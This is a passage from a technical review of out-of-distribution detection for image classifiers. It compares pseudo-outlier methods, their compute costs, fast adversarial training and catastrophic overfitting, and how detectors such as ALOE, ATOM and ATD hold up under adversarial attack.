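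They also argue that GOOD is more efficient because it skips two stages, training the image encoder and making outlier features. By Liao and colleagues' figures, this saves only 0.72 hours, or 4% of BOOD's total. The saving looks larger in Gao and colleagues' paper because they report 8.2 hours for DreamOOD's first stage, while Liao and colleagues report 0.61. The longer time may be for ImageNet-100 and the shorter one for CIFAR-100, whose images are much smaller. Gao and colleagues report that the first stage of NCIS, the extension of DreamOOD, is slower still, taking up to 13 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

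A smaller generator is the simplest way to save time on small images. Gao and colleagues say the version of GOOD with 128-by-128-pixel images needs about a tenth of the computation, and it also gave better results on CIFAR-100.

### Measured costs of GCOS and AOE

GCOS uses neither a generator nor input gradients, but the computation it needs grows with the number of classes. Karzanov and Detyniecki measured this computation on one RTX 6000 Ada GPU with artificial feature vectors.

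| Classes | Finding directions | Setting distance limits | Searching for outliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 2 | 36 | 55 |
| 100 | 165 | 23 | 380 | 568 |
| 1,000 | 1,664 | 240 | 3,845 | 5,749 |

*Milliseconds, from Karzanov and Detyniecki.*

A typical batch requires less computation than the total. Karzanov and Detyniecki say that the first two stages run only once per pass through the data, but their published algorithm also recomputes the directions for every batch. With 100 classes and about 1,600 batches per pass, the search alone adds ten minutes to each pass.

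The full ImageNet has ten times as many classes and about ten times as many images as ImageNet-100. With the same batch size, the search would take about 17 hours per pass. This counts against Karzanov and Detyniecki's description of the method as scalable, at least with the current code.

The search could probably be much faster. Each binary search takes 15 rounds, but solving a quadratic equation would give the same point directly, because the squared Mahalanobis distance along a straight line is a quadratic function of the distance travelled. The program could also process all the classes at once instead of one after another.

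Botschen and colleagues give no running times for AOE. By the cost model, its training should take 33% to 50% longer than outlier exposure with the same number of outliers. Generating the starting images takes extra compute, but only once, because AOE can reuse them.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' method removes almost all of the extra cost of adversarial training. An ordinary backward pass already computes nearly everything needed for the input gradient, since only the first layer's last multiplication is missing. The method therefore uses the same backward pass to update both the weights and the image:

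1. Run the altered batch forward and backward once.
2. Use the weight gradient to reduce the loss.
3. Use the input gradient to change the images so that the loss rises, keeping the total change within ε.
4. Repeat with the same batch until it has had m turns, then move on to the next batch.

The method makes only 1/m as many passes through the data to keep the total computation the same. Each new batch starts with the changes left over from the previous one.

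| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
| free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

*CIFAR-10 results from Shafahi and colleagues. Accuracy is in per cent, and the attack uses 20 PGD steps.*

With m = 8, free training produces models about as robust as those from seven-step PGD training, in a seventh of the time. Researchers still use it, for example to train the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

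The same trick could work for some pseudo-outlier methods, but only if they update the image and the weights with the gradient of the same loss, in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues' method and ACET do this. AOE does not, because it updates images with the gradient of the energy and weights with the gradient of the outlier-exposure loss. AOE could still share the forward pass and run a second backward pass for the energy, which would take less compute than the first. Each repetition on the outliers would then take about 4F, compared with 3F for a method that can share both passes.

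Reusing gradients can also cause problems when a batch mixes altered and unaltered images, as it would in outlier exposure. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains classifiers on such mixtures, reports that simply reusing gradients made training unstable. The suspected cause was batch normalisation, which rescales features by their mean and spread. It used averages of these values from earlier batches when altering the images, but the current batch's values when training on them.

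Using the current batch's values for both made training accuracy suspiciously high because the network could pick up information from the other images in the batch. Shuffling the images into different groups prevented this. A detector could learn a similar shortcut if all its pseudo-outliers were in the same batch.

### One step from a random start

A single FGSM step is another cheap alternative to PGD, but for years researchers believed that it could not make a classifier robust to stronger attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can if the step starts from a random point near the image:

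δ = random values between −ε and ε

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), then clip each coordinate to between −ε and ε

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness levels. The second column gives the typical size of the final change, assuming the random values are independent of the gradient's sign.

| Start and step size | Typical change | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Minutes |
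|---|---|---|---|---|
| original image, α = ε | 1.00 ε | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| random, α = ε | 0.82 ε | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12.3 |
| random, α = 1.25 ε | 0.89 ε | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12.2 |
| random, α = 2 ε | 1.00 ε | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 82.5 | 50.7 | 68.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent. All columns except the second are from Wong and colleagues, whose attack uses 50 PGD steps and ten random starts.*

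Wong and colleagues describe one-step training as equally effective as PGD training, which is true only in comparison with earlier published PGD results. When they sped up PGD training with the same techniques they used for one-step training, it was 4.6 points more robust. Much of the speed comes from these techniques, such as fewer passes through the data and less precise arithmetic. They cut seven-step training from 4,966 minutes in Mądry and colleagues' original experiments to 69, although the network was also different. Switching to one step saves another 57 minutes.

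DROCC and GLASS already add random noise before their gradient steps. AOE starts from the unaltered generated image, as in the first row of the table.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In two rows of the table, the network classifies ordinary images well but gets every image wrong under a multi-step attack. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's resistance to multi-step attacks can collapse suddenly during training while it continues to resist the single-step attack it trains on.

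Suppose, for example, that an image can change by up to 1 in one direction, and that the loss rises from 0 at the original image to 5 at a distance of 0.5, then falls back to 0 at a distance of 1. FGSM follows the rising loss with a full step of 1 and lands where the loss is 0, so training on the resulting image does not correct the peak. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches the peak after two steps. A network trained with FGSM can learn such a shape because it trains only on the two ends.

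*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps by making the final change shorter, not by making the training images more varied. FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. Wong and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since both networks that collapsed had trained on changes of the full length. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) similarly reports no collapse with a step of only 4/255.

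But a random start fails for larger values of ε, and it may only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the collapse came after about 20 passes through the data without a random start and about 70 with one.

Networks can also recover from this collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes training with plain FGSM and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever it occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, even without random starts.

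*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several other remedies. GradAlign encourages the gradients at the original and altered images to point in similar directions, which makes the loss more nearly linear between them. N-FGSM uses stronger perturbations and does not clip them to the limit. Because it works despite these larger changes, the length of the changes cannot fully explain the collapse. The same paper concludes that earlier work had not adequately explained the mechanism. Catastrophic overfitting remains a concern in recent work, and *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well other methods overcome it.

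### Could it affect pseudo-outliers?

AOE has the features that make catastrophic overfitting likely. It takes one full-length step from an unaltered image, and if ε applies to normalised inputs, that step is about four times as large as the 8/255 in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The network could learn to give high energy to points exactly one step from the seeds but low energy to the points in between. The gradient step would then no longer produce hard outliers, and AOE might work no better than adding noise.

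However, AOE's fine-tuning may be too short for a collapse. Its task also differs, because the network must reject the altered images instead of classifying them correctly.

Botschen and colleagues attacked their detectors with only a single FGSM step, which a network with catastrophic overfitting can resist, so their experiments don't show whether the detectors resist multi-step attacks. Their finding that FGSM works better than PGD in training doesn't show this either, because it concerns how well the detectors recognise outliers.

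To check for overfitting, one could run ten PGD steps on the outliers in one batch in every hundred, which would add an average of 0.2F per batch, or only 2.5% of AOE's compute. If the PGD outliers suddenly got much lower energy than the FGSM ones, the network would probably have started to overfit.

### Costs after training

Most of these methods add no computation when the detector is used. AOE, ACET, BOOD and GCOS change how the network trains, but the finished detector still needs only one forward pass per image, and computing the energy or MSP from the logits takes almost no time. ODIN needs about three times as much computation per image because it runs a forward pass, a backward pass for the input gradient and another forward pass for the altered image.

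Unlike the other training methods, GOOD with its combined score must store the training images' features and run a nearest-neighbour search for every new image. Using the energy score alone avoids both, but GOOD then loses most of its lead over BOOD on ImageNet-100.

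## Which pseudo-outliers make a detector reliable

Extra gradient steps are worth computing only if they produce more useful outliers. Four properties of the outliers seem to matter: how close they are to the training data, how varied they are, how many there are, and how many are actually in-distribution. Most papers change several of these at once, so the most useful experiments are the few that change one and hold the others fixed.

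The earliest studies compared sources of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that noise barely improved detection, generated images helped a little and real photographs helped a great deal. In 2022, Kirchheim and Ortmeier found that unlikely images from a generator helped more than uniform noise. These comparisons don't show which property of the outliers was responsible. Realism could explain both results, but the sources also differ in distance and variety.

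### Distance from the training data

A far outlier stops being useful once the network can reject it. Suppose a detector outputs the probability p that an input is ID, and its loss for an outlier is −log(1 − p). The derivative of this loss with respect to the detector's logit is p, so an outlier with p = 0.001 produces a gradient only 1/500 as large at the logit as one with p = 0.5.

The network may also reject far outliers by using a cue that other outliers lack. If all the training outliers are noise, the network can bring the loss close to zero by checking for irregular pixels, but a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal passes that check. ACET's near-perfect scores on noise and unchanged scores on photographs fit this explanation. An outlier close to the training data has no such easy cue, so the network has to find a difference in content.

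Zhu and colleagues' experiment is the best test of distance, because each version starts from the same Tiny ImageNet photographs and alters half of each batch.

| Change to half of the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none (OE) | 13.8 | 27.7 |
| gradient steps away from the ID data | 13.2 | 27.4 |
| random noise | 13.2 | 26.2 |
| one gradient step towards the ID data (FGSM) | 12.7 | 25.6 |
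| several gradient steps towards the ID data (PGD) | 11.7 | 24.8 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent, from Zhu and colleagues.*

The steps towards the ID data help most, as expected, but the differences are small. Random noise provides about half of PGD's gain on CIFAR-100, and it also provided most of the gain in Botschen and colleagues' experiments. Repeated runs varied by about half a point, so PGD's lead of 0.8 points over FGSM could be partly chance. Botschen and colleagues found that FGSM did better than PGD.

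In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained networks on different sets of 50,000 outliers. All the sets shared the same 40,000 easy images, and the other 10,000 differed in difficulty. The set with outliers closest to the boundary worked best. They present this as evidence that variety helps, but it is equally good evidence that being close to the boundary helps.

Outliers can also be too close, as BOOD's collapse on features that had not crossed a class boundary shows.

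Which pseudo-outliers count as close depends on the outliers one expects. *FodFoM* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) makes two kinds of image. For the first, it turns captions of training images into embeddings, chooses those furthest from their class's average and pushes them slightly further out. Stable Diffusion then generates images from these embeddings, and the images resemble the known classes. For the second, it blurs the object in a training photograph and keeps the background, provided the object takes up less than about half of the picture. The blurred images should help the detector recognize unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds as outliers, but they don't show the network what an unfamiliar object looks like.

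Far outliers are still useful because near ones cover only a thin region around the ID data. In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues train a small network to recognise OOD features, using both kinds. The far, easy ones are random points from the smallest box that contains the current batch's features. The near, hard ones come from a generator that imitates ID features, followed by an FGSM step that makes them look less like ID features. Adding the loss that uses both kinds lowered FPR95 from 17.9% to 8.1%, with CIFAR-10 as the training data and Tiny ImageNet as the test outliers. AUROC hardly changed, and the experiment doesn't test the two kinds separately.

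### Why gradient steps may add little variety

A gradient method can alter 50,000 images and still produce little variety, because all the gradients come from the same network. In the extreme case of a linear score w · x, the gradient is w at every image, so a sign step adds the same pattern, ε · sign(w), to all of them.

The network can then learn to detect this pattern instead of the content. Suppose an image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.05. If we multiply each value by the sign of its weight and add the results, the pattern raises the total by 3,072 × 0.05, or about 154. For images whose values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total has a standard deviation of only about 14, so the pattern is very easy to detect.

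Gradients in a real network differ between images, but many of them may still exploit the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues' results with different shares of altered outliers suggest this is a real problem.

| Share of outliers altered | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.6 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.2 | 24.2 | 25.4 |
| 50% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| 100% | 30.5 | 43.2 | 49.7 |

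*Average FPR95 in per cent on CIFAR-100, from Zhu and colleagues. Plain OE gets 27.7%.*

Altering every outlier makes the detector worse than altering none, and longer steps make it worse still. This may be because the network learns to recognise the alteration, which ordinary test outliers don't have. When some outliers remain unaltered, the network still has to reject those by their content. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the original set, which is compatible with this explanation.

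Pei and colleagues draw the step size at random to add variety, and Zhu and colleagues suggest mixing several values of ε. Both changes vary the length of the step more than its direction, so they may not stop a network from recognising a pattern that the pseudo-outliers share.

### What the diversity theorems prove

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, give a formal argument for variety. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a detector satisfies

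test error ≤ training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2M) + β

M is the number of training examples, and β is four times the lowest test error any detector could achieve. The reducible error shrinks as training improves the detector, and the complexity term depends on how flexible the network is.

More varied pseudo-outliers can reduce the shift error. Many detectors may do equally well on the training data, and the shift error measures how much the worst of them differs from the best possible detector on the test data. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of outlier and the training set contains one. A detector can be perfect in training and still accept the other three kinds, which make up 75% of the outliers. If the training set contains two kinds, such a detector can accept at most 50% of the outliers.

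The theorem says that the upper limit on the error is no higher with the more varied set. It doesn't say that the actual error is lower, because a network trained on one kind of outlier might happen to reject all four. It also needs several assumptions:

- Every training outlier is really OOD.
- The more varied set covers everything in the less varied one, so the theorem can't compare photographs of animals with photographs of buildings.
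- The network can represent the ideal boundary, and training comes close to finding it.

Adding gradient-made outliers to the original ones makes the set larger, as the theorem requires. Replacing all the originals with gradient-made outliers doesn't meet this requirement, and it fails badly in Zhu and colleagues' table.

Yao and colleagues apply the theorem to mixup, which blends two outliers pixel by pixel. They assume that a blend of two classes belongs to neither and conclude that blending adds variety. However, they don't prove that the blend is still OOD. For example, if two outliers lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the ID data lie at 5, the midpoint is ID. This is probably rare with photographs, since a blend of two seldom looks like a normal picture.

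Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem, though it concerns distance more than variety. In their model, ID data and outliers come from two Gaussians centred at μ and −μ. The detector is linear, and its direction is given by the sum of the ID points minus the sum of the outliers. They assume that gradient steps move the outliers closer to the boundary, and show that this lowers an upper bound on the false-positive rate.

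The limit falls because it allows for outliers on the wrong side of the boundary, and the assumption restricts how far across they can be. If the outliers stay on their own side, moving them closer makes this simple detector worse. With centres at 1 and −1, half the difference between the averages is 1. Moving the outliers to −0.2 reduces this to 0.6, while the random error in other directions stays the same. The theorem therefore only weakly supports gradient steps, and the experiments are more convincing.

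### Number and variety in practice

Yao and colleagues separate the effect of the number of outliers from the effect of their variety more cleanly than most studies do. They started with 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Results were fairly similar when they used a tenth of the photographs, still drawn from all 1,000 classes. When they kept that number but drew from only 100 classes, every method did significantly worse. The reduced sets still had about 128,000 images, though, so number could matter more in smaller sets.

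Their method, diverseMix, blends two outliers xᵢ and xⱼ as

x̂ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

and draws λ at random so that the outlier the network finds more familiar tends to get the larger share. If the two familiarity scores differ by 10, for instance, the default CIFAR settings give the more familiar one an average share of 73%. This favours hard outliers without computing any gradients for the images.

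| Change to the outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.4 | 16.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| small regions masked | 7.2 | 19.1 |
| ordinary mixup | 4.0 | 12.6 |
| diverseMix | 1.9 | 8.5 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent, from Yao and colleagues.*

Here noise makes detection worse, although it helped in experiments by Botschen and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. Noise may help only when the original outliers have little variety. Botschen and colleagues used about 10,000 generated images, and Zhu and colleagues used photographs from 200 classes.

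Gradient steps may have the same limitation. When Yao and colleagues ran Zhu and colleagues' method with the larger outlier set, its FPR95 was 11.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.7% for plain OE, and 18.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.5%. Some of the baseline figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. The gradient method also took 4.9 hours to train, compared with 2.2 hours for diverseMix.

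In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) study the number and variety of outliers in a harder task, where the detector has to find each unexpected object and draw a box around it. They made their outliers without gradient steps, using ChatGPT to list 90 types of object that are unusual in a street and Stable Diffusion to paint them into photographs taken from cars. This produced 15,604 outliers in 10,702 images, and they trained the detector to treat all the outliers as one extra class.

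The table shows average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects, places the boxes accurately and raises few false alarms. The first three rows are for unexpected objects in real photographs, and the columns give the share of the synthetic outliers used in training.

| Test set | 0% | 25% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 12.0 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
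| RoadAnomaly | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| LostAndFound | 5.2 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 32.2 |
| Known objects | 40.4 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 38.7 |

*Average precision in per cent, from Ilyas and colleagues.*

Training on a quarter of the outliers provides over 90% of the gain on every test set. Using all of them increases the gain by at most 2.3 points and lowers performance on known objects by another 1.3 points.

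Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing 20 types that occur in the test sets, out of 90 in total. The detector in the table lost at most 1.5 points. A second detector, Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, fell from 29.2% to 25.6% on LostAndFound. Removing 20 types that don't occur in the test sets instead lowered its score slightly more, to 25.1%. The outliers therefore seem to help by being varied, even when they don't match the test objects. But each removal also deleted about 18% of the outliers, so some of the loss could come from having fewer of them.

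### ID data among the outliers

A few ID images mislabelled as outliers do little harm if they are spread evenly across classes, but they can ruin detection for a single class if they are concentrated in it. Suppose a detector trains on equal numbers of ID images and outliers, and 10% of the outliers are really ID. If these have the same mix of classes as the ID data, the best possible detector gives ID images a 1/1.1, or 91%, probability of being ID. If they all belong to one of 100 equally common classes, it gives images of that class a probability of only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or 9%.

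Something similar happened in the street scenes, where Stable Diffusion sometimes replaced a car with another car instead of the requested object, and the new car was labeled "OOD". Ilyas and colleagues used Grounding DINO to find these mistakes, including 1,307 cars. Restoring the original cars and their labels raised average precision on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%, a larger effect than quadrupling the number of outliers had on any of the test sets.

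This check is possible when a separate model can recognise the known classes. Krumbiegel and colleagues' overlap weights address the same problem but need a density estimate.

Collected outliers have this problem too. *OpenOOD* used all of Tiny ImageNet for training and acknowledged that it was not purely OOD. Yao and colleagues' ImageNet photographs include some CIFAR classes, which violates an assumption of their theorem. They rely on random cropping to remove most of the familiar objects, but a crop from the middle of an object, such as a dog, still shows part of it.

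### How evaluation can mislead

Using the test outliers to choose a step size or another setting makes a method look better than it is. If ten settings are equally good but chance shifts each measured AUROC by about one point, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Pei and colleagues searched for ODIN's best step size and temperature separately for each group of tests, which favours ODIN. But they also examined the weight of one of their own losses on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a pair that appears in their main results.

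A detector can also learn how someone prepared the images. Zhu and colleagues' average results conceal very large differences between test sets.

| Test outliers | Normal training, MSP | OE | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN scenes, resized | 83.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 83.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 66.4 | 4.6 | 13.0 |
| textures | 82.9 | 54.1 | 34.2 |
| Places scenes | 82.3 | 77.4 | 74.4 |
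| mean | 79.6 | 27.2 | 24.4 |

*FPR95 in per cent for CIFAR-100, from Zhu and colleagues. The means are averages of the five rows.*

OE detects the resized scenes almost perfectly but barely improves detection on Places, which also consists of scenes. This is probably because the training outliers from Tiny ImageNet are resized photographs too, so the network can recognise traces of the resizing. Without the two resized sets, OE's average FPR95 is 45.4% instead of 27.2%. The gradient steps help mainly with textures and worsen the result on cropped scenes.

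Test sets made of noise can inflate an average in a similar way, as they may have done for Botschen and colleagues.

An average can also hide a weakness on near outliers. In Yao and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet-200, diverseMix has a slightly higher overall AUROC than OE (89.4% against 89.1%), but it leads by 0.8 points on far outliers and trails by 0.5 on near outliers. Zhu and colleagues' five test sets for CIFAR-100 include no near outliers in the benchmark's sense, so they can't reveal such a weakness.

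### Searching for outliers that a detector misses

Even a good test set contains only some of the possible outliers. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a procedure called EvG ("evaluation via generation") to search for others. EvG needs only the detector's score, not its gradients.

EvG uses a function g that turns a short list of numbers z into an outlier image. In one version, z controls how far to rotate, shift, scale and shear a test image. In another, it controls the colours. In a third, g is an image generator trained on the test outliers, and z has 64 coordinates. The search then draws z from the distribution

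p(z) ∝ exp(−D(g(z)) / T)

where D is the outlier score and T is a temperature. Images that the detector finds familiar have a low score and so a high probability.

To sample from this distribution, EvG repeatedly proposes a change to z. It accepts any change that lowers the score and sometimes accepts one that raises it. With T = 0.1, it has a 37% chance of accepting a rise of 0.1 and less than a 1% chance of accepting a rise of 0.5. Accepting some rises lets the search escape from places where every small change raises the score. EvG keeps the lowest-scoring image it finds.

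| Detector | Original images | Moved or rotated | Recoloured | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| CEDA | 98.7 | 63.6 | 91.2 | 43.5 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

*AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10 detectors on house numbers, from Yoon and colleagues.*

Detectors that look equally good on the original house numbers differ greatly after the search. Some of the Mahalanobis detector's settings were even tuned on images from the same dataset, but this didn't protect it. ACET's adversarial training on noise gives it no advantage over CEDA on generated house numbers, which suggests that resistance to one kind of change may not carry over to another.

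CSI, which learns features without labels and uses no training outliers, is the most reliable method here. But it takes about 150 times as long as OE to score an image, and it does worse on generated faces, with an AUROC of 48.4% against OE's 73.6%.

These figures describe the worst images the search can find, not how often a detector would fail in normal use. They are most useful for finding weaknesses that an ordinary test set misses.

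### Synthetic outliers against methods that need no retraining

For image classifiers, training with synthetic outliers doesn't yet consistently beat using a good score on an ordinary network. In 2022, *OpenOOD* concluded that methods that change training without extra data generally don't beat methods that only change the score. In the newer benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, training with real outliers greatly improves detection of near outliers for the CIFAR sets, but only slightly for ImageNet-200. SynOOD did worse than some ordinarily trained classifiers on near outliers for the full ImageNet.

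Other comparisons also favour detectors that don't retrain the network. Chen, Deng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 33.0% on CIFAR-10 for VOS, which trains on artificial features. Energy gets 31.0%, and FeatureNorm, a score based on the size of the network's features, gets 24.1%. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues report 70.9% for VOS and 52.9% for the Mahalanobis detector.

Newer methods provide the best evidence for synthetic outliers among classifiers. NPOS, which also makes artificial features, beats both of those scores with 20.6% in Chen, Deng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison. BOOD's improvement on CIFAR-100 is much larger. But retraining can help without outliers. LogitNorm, which keeps the length of the logit vector constant during training, gets 18.0% on the same CIFAR-10 tests.

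The case for retraining is much stronger in street scenes, because a better score can't help if the detector never draws a box around the object. On RoadObstacle, a detector trained only on known objects found 142 of 557 obstacles, and one trained with VOS found 16. After training on Ilyas and colleagues' painted outliers, the detector found 474. Their best detector also beat a text-prompted one that needs no retraining, with an average precision of 57.6% compared with 48.5%.

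## How detectors trained this way hold up under attack

Most of the results so far concern outliers that nobody has altered to fool the detector. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use road signs to illustrate the two ways of attacking a detector. An attacker can slightly alter a mailbox so that the detector accepts it as ID and the classifier calls it a stop sign. An attacker can also alter a stop sign so that the detector rejects it as OOD and the system fails to act on it.

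An OOD detector offers little protection against a different attack, one that makes the classifier predict the wrong class. If a small change makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the image still shows a road sign, so the detector is right to accept it. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by at most 1/255, one brightness level, to mislead the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 25%, but an MSP detector rejected only 11% of the altered images, compared with 5% of unaltered ones.

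### Attacking one side or both

The standard test runs PGD on the detector's outlier score to raise it for ID images and lower it for outliers. The attack is end-to-end if the gradient passes through the whole detector, from the score back to the pixels.

Attacks on both ID images and outliers are much harder to resist than attacks on only one of the two. Suppose ID scores average 0 and outlier scores average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 99.8%. If the attacker can move any score by 2.5, attacking only the outliers lowers their average to 1.5 and the AUROC to 86%. Attacking the ID images as well raises their average to 2.5, above that of the outliers, and the AUROC falls to 24%. A random detector would stay at 50%, because its scores don't depend on the image.

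### ALOE: training on the worst version of everything

Chen and colleagues propose ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure), which adds a search to both parts of the outlier-exposure loss:

average over ID data of [ max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max over δ of −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′ + δ) ]

No coordinate of δ may exceed ε. The first search is for the change δ that most reduces the probability of the correct class, and the second is for the change that moves the class probabilities furthest from equal. The outliers are web images, and λ is 0.5. With ε = 1/255, training uses two PGD steps and the test attack uses ten.

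| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 91.6 | 10.3 | 71.9 | 2.4 |
| OE | 98.5 | 25.1 | 87.7 | 2.9 |
| altered ID images, no outliers | 87.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 41.3 |
| altered ID images, unaltered outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| altered ID images, altered outliers (ALOE) | 98.3 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 61.2 |

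*AUROC in per cent with MSP as the score and both sides attacked at 1/255, from Chen and colleagues.*

The last two rows isolate the effect of gradient steps on the outliers. These steps help the detector resist attacks much more than they help it recognise ordinary outliers. Without an attack, they raise the score by half a point on CIFAR-10 and lower it by almost a point on CIFAR-100. Under attack, they raise it by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100.

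ALOE's detectors are still far from reliable under attack. A threshold that accepts 95% of attacked ID images also accepts 54% of attacked outliers on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100. Adding ODIN's test-time step helps slightly, raising attacked AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 92.7%. With changes of up to 4/255, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 drops to 75.5%. Detectors for German traffic signs hold up better, with ALOE reaching an AUROC of 99.0% at 1/255 and 89.5% at 4/255, compared with 96.1% and 66.9% for plain OE.

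One weakness of ALOE is that its search on ID images doesn't match the attack on the detector. The search succeeds most when the network becomes confident in a wrong class, but an MSP detector accepts such an image because its maximum probability is high. The attacker instead tries to make the class probabilities equal.

### ATOM: choosing which outliers to attack

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains a network with an extra class for outliers and uses that class's probability as the outlier score. Before each pass through the training data, it draws 400,000 web images and ranks them from most to least familiar. When the training data is CIFAR-10, it skips the first 50,000 and uses the next 100,000 as training outliers. It applies five PGD steps, with ε = 8/255, to half of the outliers in each batch and leaves the ID images unaltered.

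ATOM skips the most familiar web images because some of them are probably in-distribution images that the researchers failed to remove. When ATOM skipped none, the network accepted 37% of attacked outliers instead of 21%. Skipping none worked best when the training data were house numbers, which hardly overlap with the web images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
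|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 3.7 | 56.3 | 99.9 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
| random outliers, altered | 2.7 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 51.5 | 70.3 |
| chosen outliers, unaltered | 1.9 | 30.6 | 99.9 | 36.9 | 100.0 |
| chosen outliers, altered (ATOM) | 1.7 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 38.7 |

*FPR95 in per cent, from Chen and colleagues. Only the outliers are attacked. "Corrupted" means the most familiar-looking of 75 blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded copies of each outlier.*

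Choosing which outliers to train on accounts for most of the gain on ordinary and corrupted images, but it doesn't help against an attack unless the network also trains on altered outliers. ATOM, which does both, had half the error rate under attack of a network trained on altered random outliers. It also beat ACET, which let through 74% of attacked outliers for CIFAR-10 when trained on the same web images.

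### Why stronger attacks changed the picture

Two years later, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested these and other defences using end-to-end PGD with a perturbation size of 8/255, which they argue is still too small to change what an image shows. They averaged the results over eight sets of outliers.

| Detector | No attack | ID attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
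| adversarial training on ID data, Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 23.2 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

*AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10, from Azizmalayeri and colleagues. ATD is their own method.*

When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, every earlier detector tested did worse than guessing, with the best scoring 41.5%. Most of these detectors faced only ten attack steps, while ATD faced 100, so the comparison, if anything, favours the older methods.

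Earlier evaluations missed these failures for several reasons. The ALOE experiments mostly used changes of 1/255 instead of 8/255. The ATOM experiments didn't alter ID images, which are ATOM's weak point because it never trains on altered ones. Experiments on a third defence, OSAD, attacked its classifier instead of its detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered ID images to mislead OSAD's classifier, the detector's AUROC was 81.3%, but when they attacked the detector itself, it was 54.4%.

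ATOM also did worse than in its original evaluation when only the outliers were attacked, with an AUROC of 44.7% compared with 88.9%. The two evaluations used different test sets, so attack strength may not explain the whole difference.

### ATD: generated features that need no attack

ATD (adversarially trained discriminator) combines real outliers with generated ones. It starts with a network that has already had adversarial training on ID data and uses its features. A generator learns to produce similar feature vectors, and a discriminator D learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator maximises

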